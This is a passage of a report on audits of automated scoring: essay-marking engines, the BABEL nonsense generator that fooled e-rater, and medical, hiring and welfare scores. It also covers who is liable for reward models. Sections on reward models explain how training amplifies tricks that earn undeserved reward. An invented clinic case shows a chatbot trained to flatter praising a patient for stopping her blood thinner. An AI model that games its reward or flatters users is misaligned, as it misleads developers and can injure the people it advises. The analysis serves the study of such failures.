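In mid-July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some marks on the state's MCAS test did not fit the essays. A district official described three essays. One mark was off by one point and another by two, and the third essay had scored 0 out of 7 but the official gave it 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, traced the marks to a technical fault, which it fixed in early August. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. Cognia had the affected essays marked again and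 rechecked the distribution of marks in random batches. The state said the fault had affected one or two students per district on average, but its totals work out to nearly ten essays per district.

Massachusetts already had people checking the engine's marks. A person as well as the engine marks every grade 10 essay, and people check 10 per cent of essays in grades 3 to 8, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. If the faulty marks were spread evenly, people should have read at least 140 of the wrongly marked essays. Nobody raised the alarm, most likely because averaging hid the errors. Even if every faulty mark was six points out, kappa, a measure of agreement between markers, would have fallen by only about 0.01, assuming a typical spread of marks. Requiring someone to investigate each large disagreement might have caught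 the fault before any school saw the results.

The teacher caught it because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems before families get the final reports. A state can also stop using an engine. New Hampshire went back to human markers in 2024 after at least five years of automated marking. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) describes the change as temporary.

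### Appeals in Texas

Texas parents and districts can ask for a person to re-mark a test. This costs $50, which a district pays only if the score stays the same. Scores cannot go down. By late July 2025, districts and parents had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests from that school year, and 28 per cent of those submitted had gained points. In Dallas, 35 per cent of 5,420 tests gained points, down from 43 per cent the year before. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores went up, and seven students who had failed English passed.

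These rates do not show that the engine marks too low. In the random sample from 2024, the engine and the human markers differed on 39 to 51 per cent of essays, depending on the question and criterion. If the human mark was higher in half of those cases, re-marking essays at random would raise the marks of 20 to 25 per cent of them on any one criterion. The statewide rate of 28 per cent is not much higher, even though districts choose the tests whose marks they expect to go up.

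The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Of roughly 450 tests that Dallas submitted, 85 per cent gained points, and nearly 40 per cent rose by four or more on a 10-point scale. In 2024 only about 7 per cent of third-grade essays had differed by even two marks on either criterion. Either Dallas chose its cases very well or something went wrong with that exam. The automatic zeros are a sensible place to look first, because no human marker checks them and correcting a wrong one would produce a jump of this size. Re-marking a random sample of third-grade essays would help to show which explanation is right.

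A Texas court ruled against school districts whose lawsuit included a challenge to the scoring engine. It reasoned that a re-mark shows whether the engine and a person agree, but not necessarily which was right. That is fair for a single essay, but large differences that are mostly in one direction are evidence that the engine is not doing its job of reproducing human marks.

Appeals also favour people who can afford them. The principal of the Dallas school thought that its parents, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50. The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that since December 2025 the state has automatically re-marked essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level. This directs human effort to the essays where a small error matters most, without anyone having to request it.

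Simpler scoring rules need review as well. In 2026, after an annual check, about 27,200 Texas students received extra credit for answers of a word or phrase. The state says the engine had not marked these answers. The Texas Tribune reports that an official gave "ferst" for "first" as an example of an answer that might earn credit.

### Essays built to score well

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that writes a long, grammatical but meaningless essay from up to three keywords. One sentence reads, "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted its essays to a GRE practice website that used the automated marker e-rater. Of 38 essays, 16 got the top mark of 6 and none got less than 4.

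BABEL's essays scored well because they had the features e-rater measured, though they lacked the quality those features were meant to indicate. E-rater judged vocabulary partly by the length and rarity of words, and development and organisation by the number and length of an essay's parts. Perelman often interleaved paragraphs from two BABEL essays to make a longer one, and 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays were 950 to 999 words long.

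ETS responded with a detector for BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that it separated these essays from genuine ones perfectly in their tests. It flagged 76 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human experts had already given all 76 the lowest mark or judged them unscorable. In important exams, a flagged essay typically goes to a person.

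Perelman objects that no student could have used BABEL in an exam room. The realistic danger is a student who has learned to pad an essay and insert memorised rare words, and the detector was not built to catch that. An earlier ETS study is somewhat reassuring, because 80 to 90 per cent of marks stayed the same when researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms. But the study tested only these small changes. Cahill and colleagues accept that developers will not think of every trick and partly rely on outsiders to find them.

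### Language models as markers

A language model can mark essays without being trained on marked ones. On one question from a widely used public set of essays, general chatbots used this way have reached kappas (a measure of agreement, here with human markers) of about 0.6 to 0.8, compared with about 0.84 for models trained on marked essays. Those chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

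Kappa also doesn't show which aspects of writing each kind of marker scores well. In a comparison on young children's writing that Measurement Incorporated's *Research & Expertise* summarises, the best prompted model was closer to human markers on organisation and style, while an older type of engine was closer on the development of ideas and on surface features. Every model showed some differences between groups of students.

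Automated marking is well established. In New Jersey, machines alone marked about 90 per cent of essays on the state tests in the year before a new version came in, according to Government Technology. But the large state programmes have not simply handed essays to chatbots. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, said in 2025 that this was "absolutely not the case" there.

A testing company can skip approval more easily with a language model, because it can write a prompt and start marking before anyone has marked an essay by hand. It still needs human marks to check the results, and needs them again whenever someone rewords the prompt or the supplier updates the model. Re-marking old scripts also becomes more useful, because a change in their marks can reveal an update that nobody announced.

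### One essay or a million answers

Much of this also applies to reward models. When people check a sample of a trained model's answers, the developer could investigate each large disagreement between their scores and the reward model's, instead of looking only at the average. During training, people could not keep up with every answer the reward model scores with low confidence, but the developer could leave those answers out of the update until someone has read them.

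The comparison with exam marking is limited because a model in training makes far more attempts than a student. A student writes one essay and learns the mark weeks later, while the model gets a score for every answer and changes in response. Suppose one answer in 10,000 happens to contain a trick that produces an undeserved high score. A student is very unlikely to stumble on it, but a model that writes a million answers will produce it about 100 times, and training will make the trick more common each time it earns a higher reward. A coaching school is a better parallel than a single student, because it can learn from thousands of results and teach what raises marks.

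High agreement with human markers on ordinary answers is weaker evidence for a reward model than for an exam engine. E-rater passed its comparisons with human markers on real essays because nobody had written those essays to exploit its proxies for quality, but it still gave top marks to nonsense generated by BABEL. A model trained with a reward model produces answers more like BABEL's, because training favours whatever scores well. Its answers usually make sense, though, so it is harder for a human reader to see when a high score is undeserved.

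No one appeals against a reward model's scores on the user's behalf, either. A student given too low a mark knows about it and has a reason to complain. EU law also treats exam scoring as a high-risk use of AI. But the typical fault in a reward model is a score that is too high, and even a perfect appeals system would miss it. Students do not appeal against marks that are too high, and Texas would not lower the marks if they did. Only the developer can arrange for people to read the answers that a reward model scores highest.

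## Have audits of medical, hiring and welfare scores prevented harm?

Audits of medical, hiring and welfare scores have found serious faults, and some owners then fixed or dropped the scores. There is much less evidence that these changes prevented harm, because few studies follow patients, applicants or families after an audit. These people are also less likely than students to spot a fault, because many never learn they were scored.

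### The medical score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Some chose the patients using a commercial score that predicted the cost of each person's care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of the score in *Science*, using records from one large hospital. The score did not use race as an input, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses.

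The score was flawed because it used medical cost as a proxy for medical need. Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so a score that predicted cost accurately understated their needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". If the vendor had compared its predictions with later bills, as banks compare credit scores with later defaults, it would have found little wrong.

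Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the score selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would rise to 46.5 per cent if the programme replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Ragnedda and Ruiu credit the whole increase to a better target, which overstates the effect of changing the target alone. When Obermeyer's team built its own predictors, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group if the predictor was trained to predict cost and 26.7 per cent if it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

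The vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. This changed what the score predicted but required no new kind of data. The test used existing records, so it does not show how many hospitals adopted a better score or whether any patient got more care.

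### The sepsis score

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a score that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

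In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis score on their own hospital's patients and got an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the score caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff relying on the score would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case, and would still have missed two-thirds of cases.

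Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's scores, not only the one for sepsis, did worse and varied more in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

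This is partly because Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the score partly reflected what staff knew. The second version, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

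In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version triggered the alerts while the first scored the same patients silently. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each version's cut-off to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

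| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the outside results were about as good as Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. This is the best evidence in the field that outside testing can lead to a better scorer. Even so, about three-quarters or more of the patients flagged by the second version did not have sepsis. The cut-off that caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

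The results may also slightly overstate how well both versions perform. Wong and colleagues left out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases because those patients became ill within an hour, before standard blood test results were available, and Epic advises against relying on the second version's score that early. The study measured prediction and did not test whether more patients survived.

Healthcare organisations have also been slow to adopt the better version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 of them used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

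### New York's audit law

The studies of the care and sepsis scores were voluntary. New York City tried making audits compulsory with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

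The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

Here is an invented example for race and ethnicity:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 300 | 144 | 48% | 0.96 |
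| Hispanic | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.76 |

Federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of *adverse impact* if the difference is also statistically significant. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.76, and the difference is significant. But the New York law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could post this result and keep using the tool, though it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

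In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

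The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters were sent to the wrong place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

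Relying on complaints was a design mistake. Job applicants, like borrowers, cannot see how a score treats a whole group, so an enforcer has to investigate without waiting for complaints.

### How a good average hides a bad job

Even a properly conducted audit can miss bias if it combines very different jobs. In Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, the economist Sarah Bana gives the example of a tool that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each:

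| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 | 70 | 0.71 (white) |
| Finance | 70 | 50 | 0.71 (Black) |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job shows adverse impact, but the combined figures look perfect.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme version of this in real data. The study examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that had used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90.

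The researchers then looked at each position separately. Of the 772 with enough data, 17.6 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants, or 10.6 per cent after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to this smaller set of positions. For Asian applicants, the tool showed adverse impact at 5.3 per cent of positions. If the tool had recommended every group at those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

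Dunham's headline that the tool "passed its audit" slightly overstates the finding. The data ends in December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, so the study shows what a combined audit can miss, not that a particular New York audit missed it. Adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers could not tell which applicants would have done the job well, and only about 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race.

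Still, the city's guidance encourages the same mistake, because its worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio for each position instead. But ratios for small groups are unreliable, and many positions have too few applicants to test. An auditor could publish both the overall figure and the ratio for every position with enough applicants to make it reliable.

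An audit of one employer also cannot detect whether the same people are rejected repeatedly when many employers buy from one vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions, the vendor pymetrics recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. If ten independent tools each rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the average rate in this data, only about 1 person in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. This comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may choose harder jobs. But Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance predicts when they allowed for each position's rejection rate.

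### Two Dutch welfare scores

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk score to help choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. One input was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Officials demanded that many parents repay all the benefit they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of small errors or unproven suspicions of fraud. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

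The score was only part of the cause. Officials also targeted families without using it, and strict repayment rules meant that a check could ruin a family financially. If the score had treated every nationality equally but the rules had stayed the same, families would still have been ruined, though a different mix of them.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the Dutch tax authority's treatment of a group of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own legal advisers recommended compensating them. The authority did not follow the recommendation. The Dutch data protection regulator ruled the authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in 2020 and fined it 2.75 million euros the next year, far too late for most of the families.

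Amsterdam then tried to build a fairer score, called Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with it. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the difference nearly disappeared in tests.

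In 2023 Amsterdam tried the score on about 1,600 real applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, and the score now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project.

A correction that works on past cases can fail on new ones if the applicants are different. Chance may also have exaggerated the reversal, because the pilot was so small. The pymetrics results are similar on a much larger scale, because the company aims to remove bias from each model before using it.

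Of these cases, Amsterdam's pilot is the clearest example of testing that prevented harm. The city tested the score on a limited number of people, had caseworkers' results for comparison, and was able to stop.

### When a person makes the final decision

Owners of welfare scores often say that the score is only advice and a trained person makes the decision. Three recent studies of US child-protection agencies suggest that having a person decide protects families in some places but not in others.

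Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a risk under 5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35 per cent.

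The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying it relied too much on the family's history. The researchers found only two cases where a high score changed a decision. The county had only just introduced the tool, so the workers' habits may have changed later.

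*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. After agencies adopted such scores, the number of investigations did not rise, and a much smaller share of them confirmed abuse or neglect. The paper argues that workers short of time fall back on the score. This explanation is plausible, but the data does not record the reasons for workers' decisions, so it is weaker evidence of how they think than the transcripts are.

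The best evidence that such a score can help comes from a randomised trial that followed 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). When supervisors could see the score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

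An audit of a score's accuracy would not have predicted these differences, so an auditor also needs to study what staff do with the score. The same bias would do much more damage in an office where staff follow the scores than in one where they ignore most of them. Training a language model on a reward signal is more like the office where staff follow the scores, because nobody reviews each score before it changes the model. A reward model therefore needs to be more reliable than a score that a sceptical caseworker reads.

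### Audits that nobody published

Most automated scores in poorer countries have had no known independent audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems already in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia over ten years. By their strictest definition, there were 10 to 15. Latin America's public sector alone has at least 234 documented algorithms. The authors work for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would gain from more demand for them. Their search may have missed some audits, but a few more would not close so large a gap.

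Eticas completed two audits in Latin America that its clients never released. One covered a national score for children at risk, built on data about 3.9 million children. Officials described the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but it predicted whether the child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers had compared five possible targets and chosen this one because they could predict it best. Many abused children never enter the programme, because it has no room for them or the authorities never hear of them.

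The headline accuracy figure was also misleading. The score had an AUC of 0.94, which sounds excellent. But only about 3 children in 1,000 entered the programme, and the score caught 73 per cent of them at the level that triggered an alert. If alerts went to the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores, the figures per 100,000 children would be roughly these:

| | Entered the programme | Did not | Total |
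|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 1 alert in 23 would be for a child who entered the programme, and 81 children who entered it would get no alert. A caseworker told only that the score was "94 per cent accurate" would probably trust it too much.

The auditors also found that the score was applied every month to 16- and 17-year-olds, an age group the developers had left out of its training data. Indigenous children received higher risk scores even though indigenous status was not an input. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020 with recommendations for each problem, and says it cannot tell whether the government adopted any of them.

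### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills meant to make auditors more trustworthy, CIO Dive reported. The bills regulate auditors but do not require any company to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Starting in January 2029, the enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bans unregistered auditors from conducting or selling a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or have interests that would compromise their independence, but they may accept reasonable pay from the client. They also may not audit a system for which they had significant responsibility as an employee in the previous 12 months.

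The legislature weakened one of the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

Each audit report must list the faults, the evidence and anything the auditor could not examine. It goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, which could help a court or regulator.

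SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organisations" that assess the risks of AI. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives this job to an existing state agency. It does not create the new safety commission that some summaries still describe. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

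An approved organisation may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, but need not report what it found at particular companies. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place will be relevant but not conclusive, which gives companies some reason to volunteer for one.

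These rules address real problems with competence and conflicts of interest, but they would not have made anyone release the child-welfare report or made hospitals replace the old sepsis score.

### What made an audit matter

The main point of *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) is that an audit produces information that somebody else has to use. The usefulness of that information depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. The cases support this, but they also suggest that the power to act on audit findings matters more than Californian lawmakers assumed.

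| Case | Who examined it | What they could see | Published? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care score | University researchers | Scores, costs and health records | Yes | Vendor helped to test a better target |
| Sepsis score | Hospital researchers | Scores and health records | Yes | New version, slow adoption |
| New York hiring tools | Auditors paid by employers or vendors | Selection data, sometimes from several employers | Rarely found | No duty to act on the result |
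| Latin American child-welfare score | Outside auditor working for a ministry | Detailed data, under a confidentiality agreement | No | Unknown |
| Amsterdam welfare score | The city | Everything | Yes | City ended the project |

Auditors' independence was not enough to prevent harm in the child-welfare case, and Amsterdam prevented harm without much of it. The city had promised not to use an unfair score and had no sales to protect, whereas a vendor or an employer facing lawsuits has more reason to ignore problems.

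The pymetrics case suggests that an auditor's freedom to choose the question may matter as much as who pays for the audit. In a study funded by pymetrics, researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That finding may well be correct, but it covered only how the company built its models. Bommasani and colleagues later studied what happened to applicants, under an agreement that barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research.

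Auditors may be unable to audit a system without access to it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, was refused access, and had to publish its methods and a report on human rights instead.

Publication helps most when nobody has a duty to act. Hospitals that read the sepsis studies could test their own version or switch it off. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that publication, rather than regulation, turns an audit into accountability. But one of their own examples depended on a court, because publicity alone could not have forced the city of Buenos Aires to open its records. Two civil society groups in Argentina challenged a face-recognition system that the city used to find fugitives. Experts examined the system on a court's orders and found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the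 list of fugitives. The system was then declared unconstitutional.

### Can an audit approve the wrong goal?

The most serious objection to auditing is that a good result can make a bad policy look respectable. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict and turns it into a technical target, which even an honest auditor may then approve.

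A hiring tool that chose applicants by coin toss would have an impact ratio close to 1.0 for every large group, although it would be useless. Each pymetrics model learned to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics' database by how they played games. A New York audit would not test whether playing like the current staff predicts good work.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to answer four more questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gets the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first, the owner would have to name the system's proxies, explain why they represent the real goal, and say what would happen without automation. They would add the questions to existing assessments rather than create a new regulator.

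Defenders of audits can reply that good ones already examine the score's goal. The best-known finding about the care score was that cost was the wrong target, and Eticas found a similar problem with the child-welfare score. Narrower audits are also useful. Hardly anyone disputes the sepsis score's goal, but outside tests showed that the score worked badly.

Auditors have no special authority over political choices, which is a harder problem for Ragnedda and Ruiu. In Amsterdam, a council that represents welfare recipients opposed Smart Check altogether, and no measurement could have settled whether the city should score people for possible fraud. A longer questionnaire could also become routine paperwork for every owner. The first of the four questions is the most useful because an auditor can test part of the answer. The auditor can take a sample of cases, measure something closer to the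 real goal, and check whether the proxy ranks the cases the same way.

A developer could run a similar check on a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. The developer could ask doctors which of two answers to a medical question gives the safer advice, repeat this for a few hundred questions, and measure how often the reward model scores the doctors' choice higher. The model may predict ordinary users' preferences very well but still rank answers differently from the doctors, just as the care score predicted costs well but failed to identify many of the sickest patients.

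## Who answers for a faulty score, and which laws reach a reward model?

Checking a reward model against doctors' judgements takes few resources, but someone has to be responsible for doing it. When several organisations contribute to a chatbot, each can assume that another has done the checking. The law assigns some of this responsibility, but mostly for the finished chatbot and seldom for the reward model used to train it.

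### Four parties and one injured patient

In an invented case, a labelling firm pays annotators to compare answers and sells the results to a research lab. The annotators choose the flattering answer in 55 per cent of otherwise equal pairs. The lab trains a reward model on the comparisons and publishes it under an open-source licence. The model adds 0.2 to the score of flattering answers.

A company downloads the reward model and uses it to train another developer's language model as a chatbot. In the idealised calculation from the first section, with a KL weight of 0.05, the share of answers that flatter the user rises from 2 to 53 per cent. A clinic then offers the chatbot to its patients. A woman who takes a blood thinner writes that she feels well and wants to stop. The chatbot praises her for listening to her body. She stops taking the drug and has a stroke.

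| Party | What it knew | What it could test | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Its instructions and its annotators' habits | Whether annotators favour flattery, with about 780 matched pairs | Instructions, training and filtering |
| Lab | The comparisons and the scores, but not who would use them | The bonus for flattery, with about 200 pairs and no human labels | Future versions and the published warnings, but not copies already downloaded |
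| Company | How it trained the chatbot, but perhaps not how the lab got its data | How often the chatbot flatters, by reading 20 answers from before training and 20 from after | The reward signals, the KL weight and the chatbot |
| Clinic | Its patients and what they ask | The chatbot's answers to typical patients' questions | The chatbot's instructions, its permitted uses and whether to keep it |

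Training enlarges the fault, so it becomes easier to see further down the chain, but it also becomes harder to trace. The clinic could have noticed the flattery within an hour by posing as a patient, but it had no way to learn that the cause was a slight preference among annotators it had never heard of.

At a large AI company, the first three parties may be teams in one building, but they can still have the same gaps between them. Redwood Research suspected that such a gap had let private reasoning reach Anthropic's graders.

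### Three ways to assign responsibility

One rule would hold whoever controls the objective responsible. Here that is mainly the company, which chose the reward model, set the KL weight that turned a small bonus into a habit, and is the only party that can retrain the chatbot. But the company did not write the whole objective, and it could argue that it chose the top-ranked model on a public benchmark in good faith. The rule is easiest to apply when one company collects the preferences, trains the reward model and releases the chatbot.

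Many legal economists would place the loss on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. The lab looks like that party, because its test needs little more than computing time and one correction would help everyone who downloads the next version. But the company's test takes only a little more effort, since someone can read 40 answers in an hour or two. The hard part was thinking to test for flattery, and every developer has had reason to do so since April 2025. Making the lab pay could also discourage labs from publishing reward models, and nearly all independent audits of reward models have depended on published ones.

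A test from US negligence law shows why it is hard to pick only one party. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if they omit a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the chatbot has 5 million conversations a year, and one in a million leads to an injury that costs €300,000. The expected loss is €1.5 million a year. The labelling firm's test is the most expensive of the three upstream ones. With three annotators per pair and five minutes per judgement, it takes 195 hours, or about €5,000 at €25 an hour. If a test would probably have led to a repair, the firm, the lab and the company were all careless.

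The third rule makes whoever deals directly with the user responsible. The patient knows the clinic and may not know that the other three exist. The clinic can't repair the chatbot, but it can pay her and then try to recover the money from the company. A small clinic, though, may have had to accept standard terms that exclude such claims.

The three rules suit different purposes. The patient should be able to claim compensation from those closest to her in the supply chain, since she cannot be expected to investigate the rest of it, and those who pay her should be able to recover the money from parties further up. The company should have to make repairs, because nobody else can. The lab and the labelling firm should answer for faults they knew about or could easily have found, since neither can foresee every use of its work.

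### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most duties between two roles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. So the company is the chatbot's provider and the clinic is its deployer, at least at first.

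The labelling firm is neither, because it sells data. The lab's position is less obvious. The European Commission explains that a model does not count as an AI system until somebody adds components such as a user interface, so a published file of weights probably does not count as one.

The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, watch how it performs and tell the provider about serious incidents. The high-risk list includes scores that decide who gets credit, a job, a school place or a welfare benefit, but not scores that rate a chatbot's answers.

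Whether the clinic's chatbot is high-risk depends on its purpose:

| Purpose | Likely status | Main high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Not high-risk, but patients must know they are talking to AI | Never |
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Advising patients on treatment | Usually a medical device that needs outside certification, so high-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

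These dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The main duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Some chatbots will stay exempt for longer. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The company in the example could therefore lose its exemption by retraining the chatbot to flatter less, if that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

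### When the monitoring and incident rules apply

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and review evidence of how the system performs in use, under a written plan. NIST's workshops left open who should do this monitoring, and for high-risk systems Article 72 assigns it to the provider. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents.

Published guides give different dates for when these two articles start to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* give 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 or August 2028 for both incident reporting and the main high-risk duties.

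The text of the law supports the earlier date. Article 113 of the Act, as amended, sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists the exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions them. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) likewise notes that the amendment kept the general date except for provisions with their own dates.

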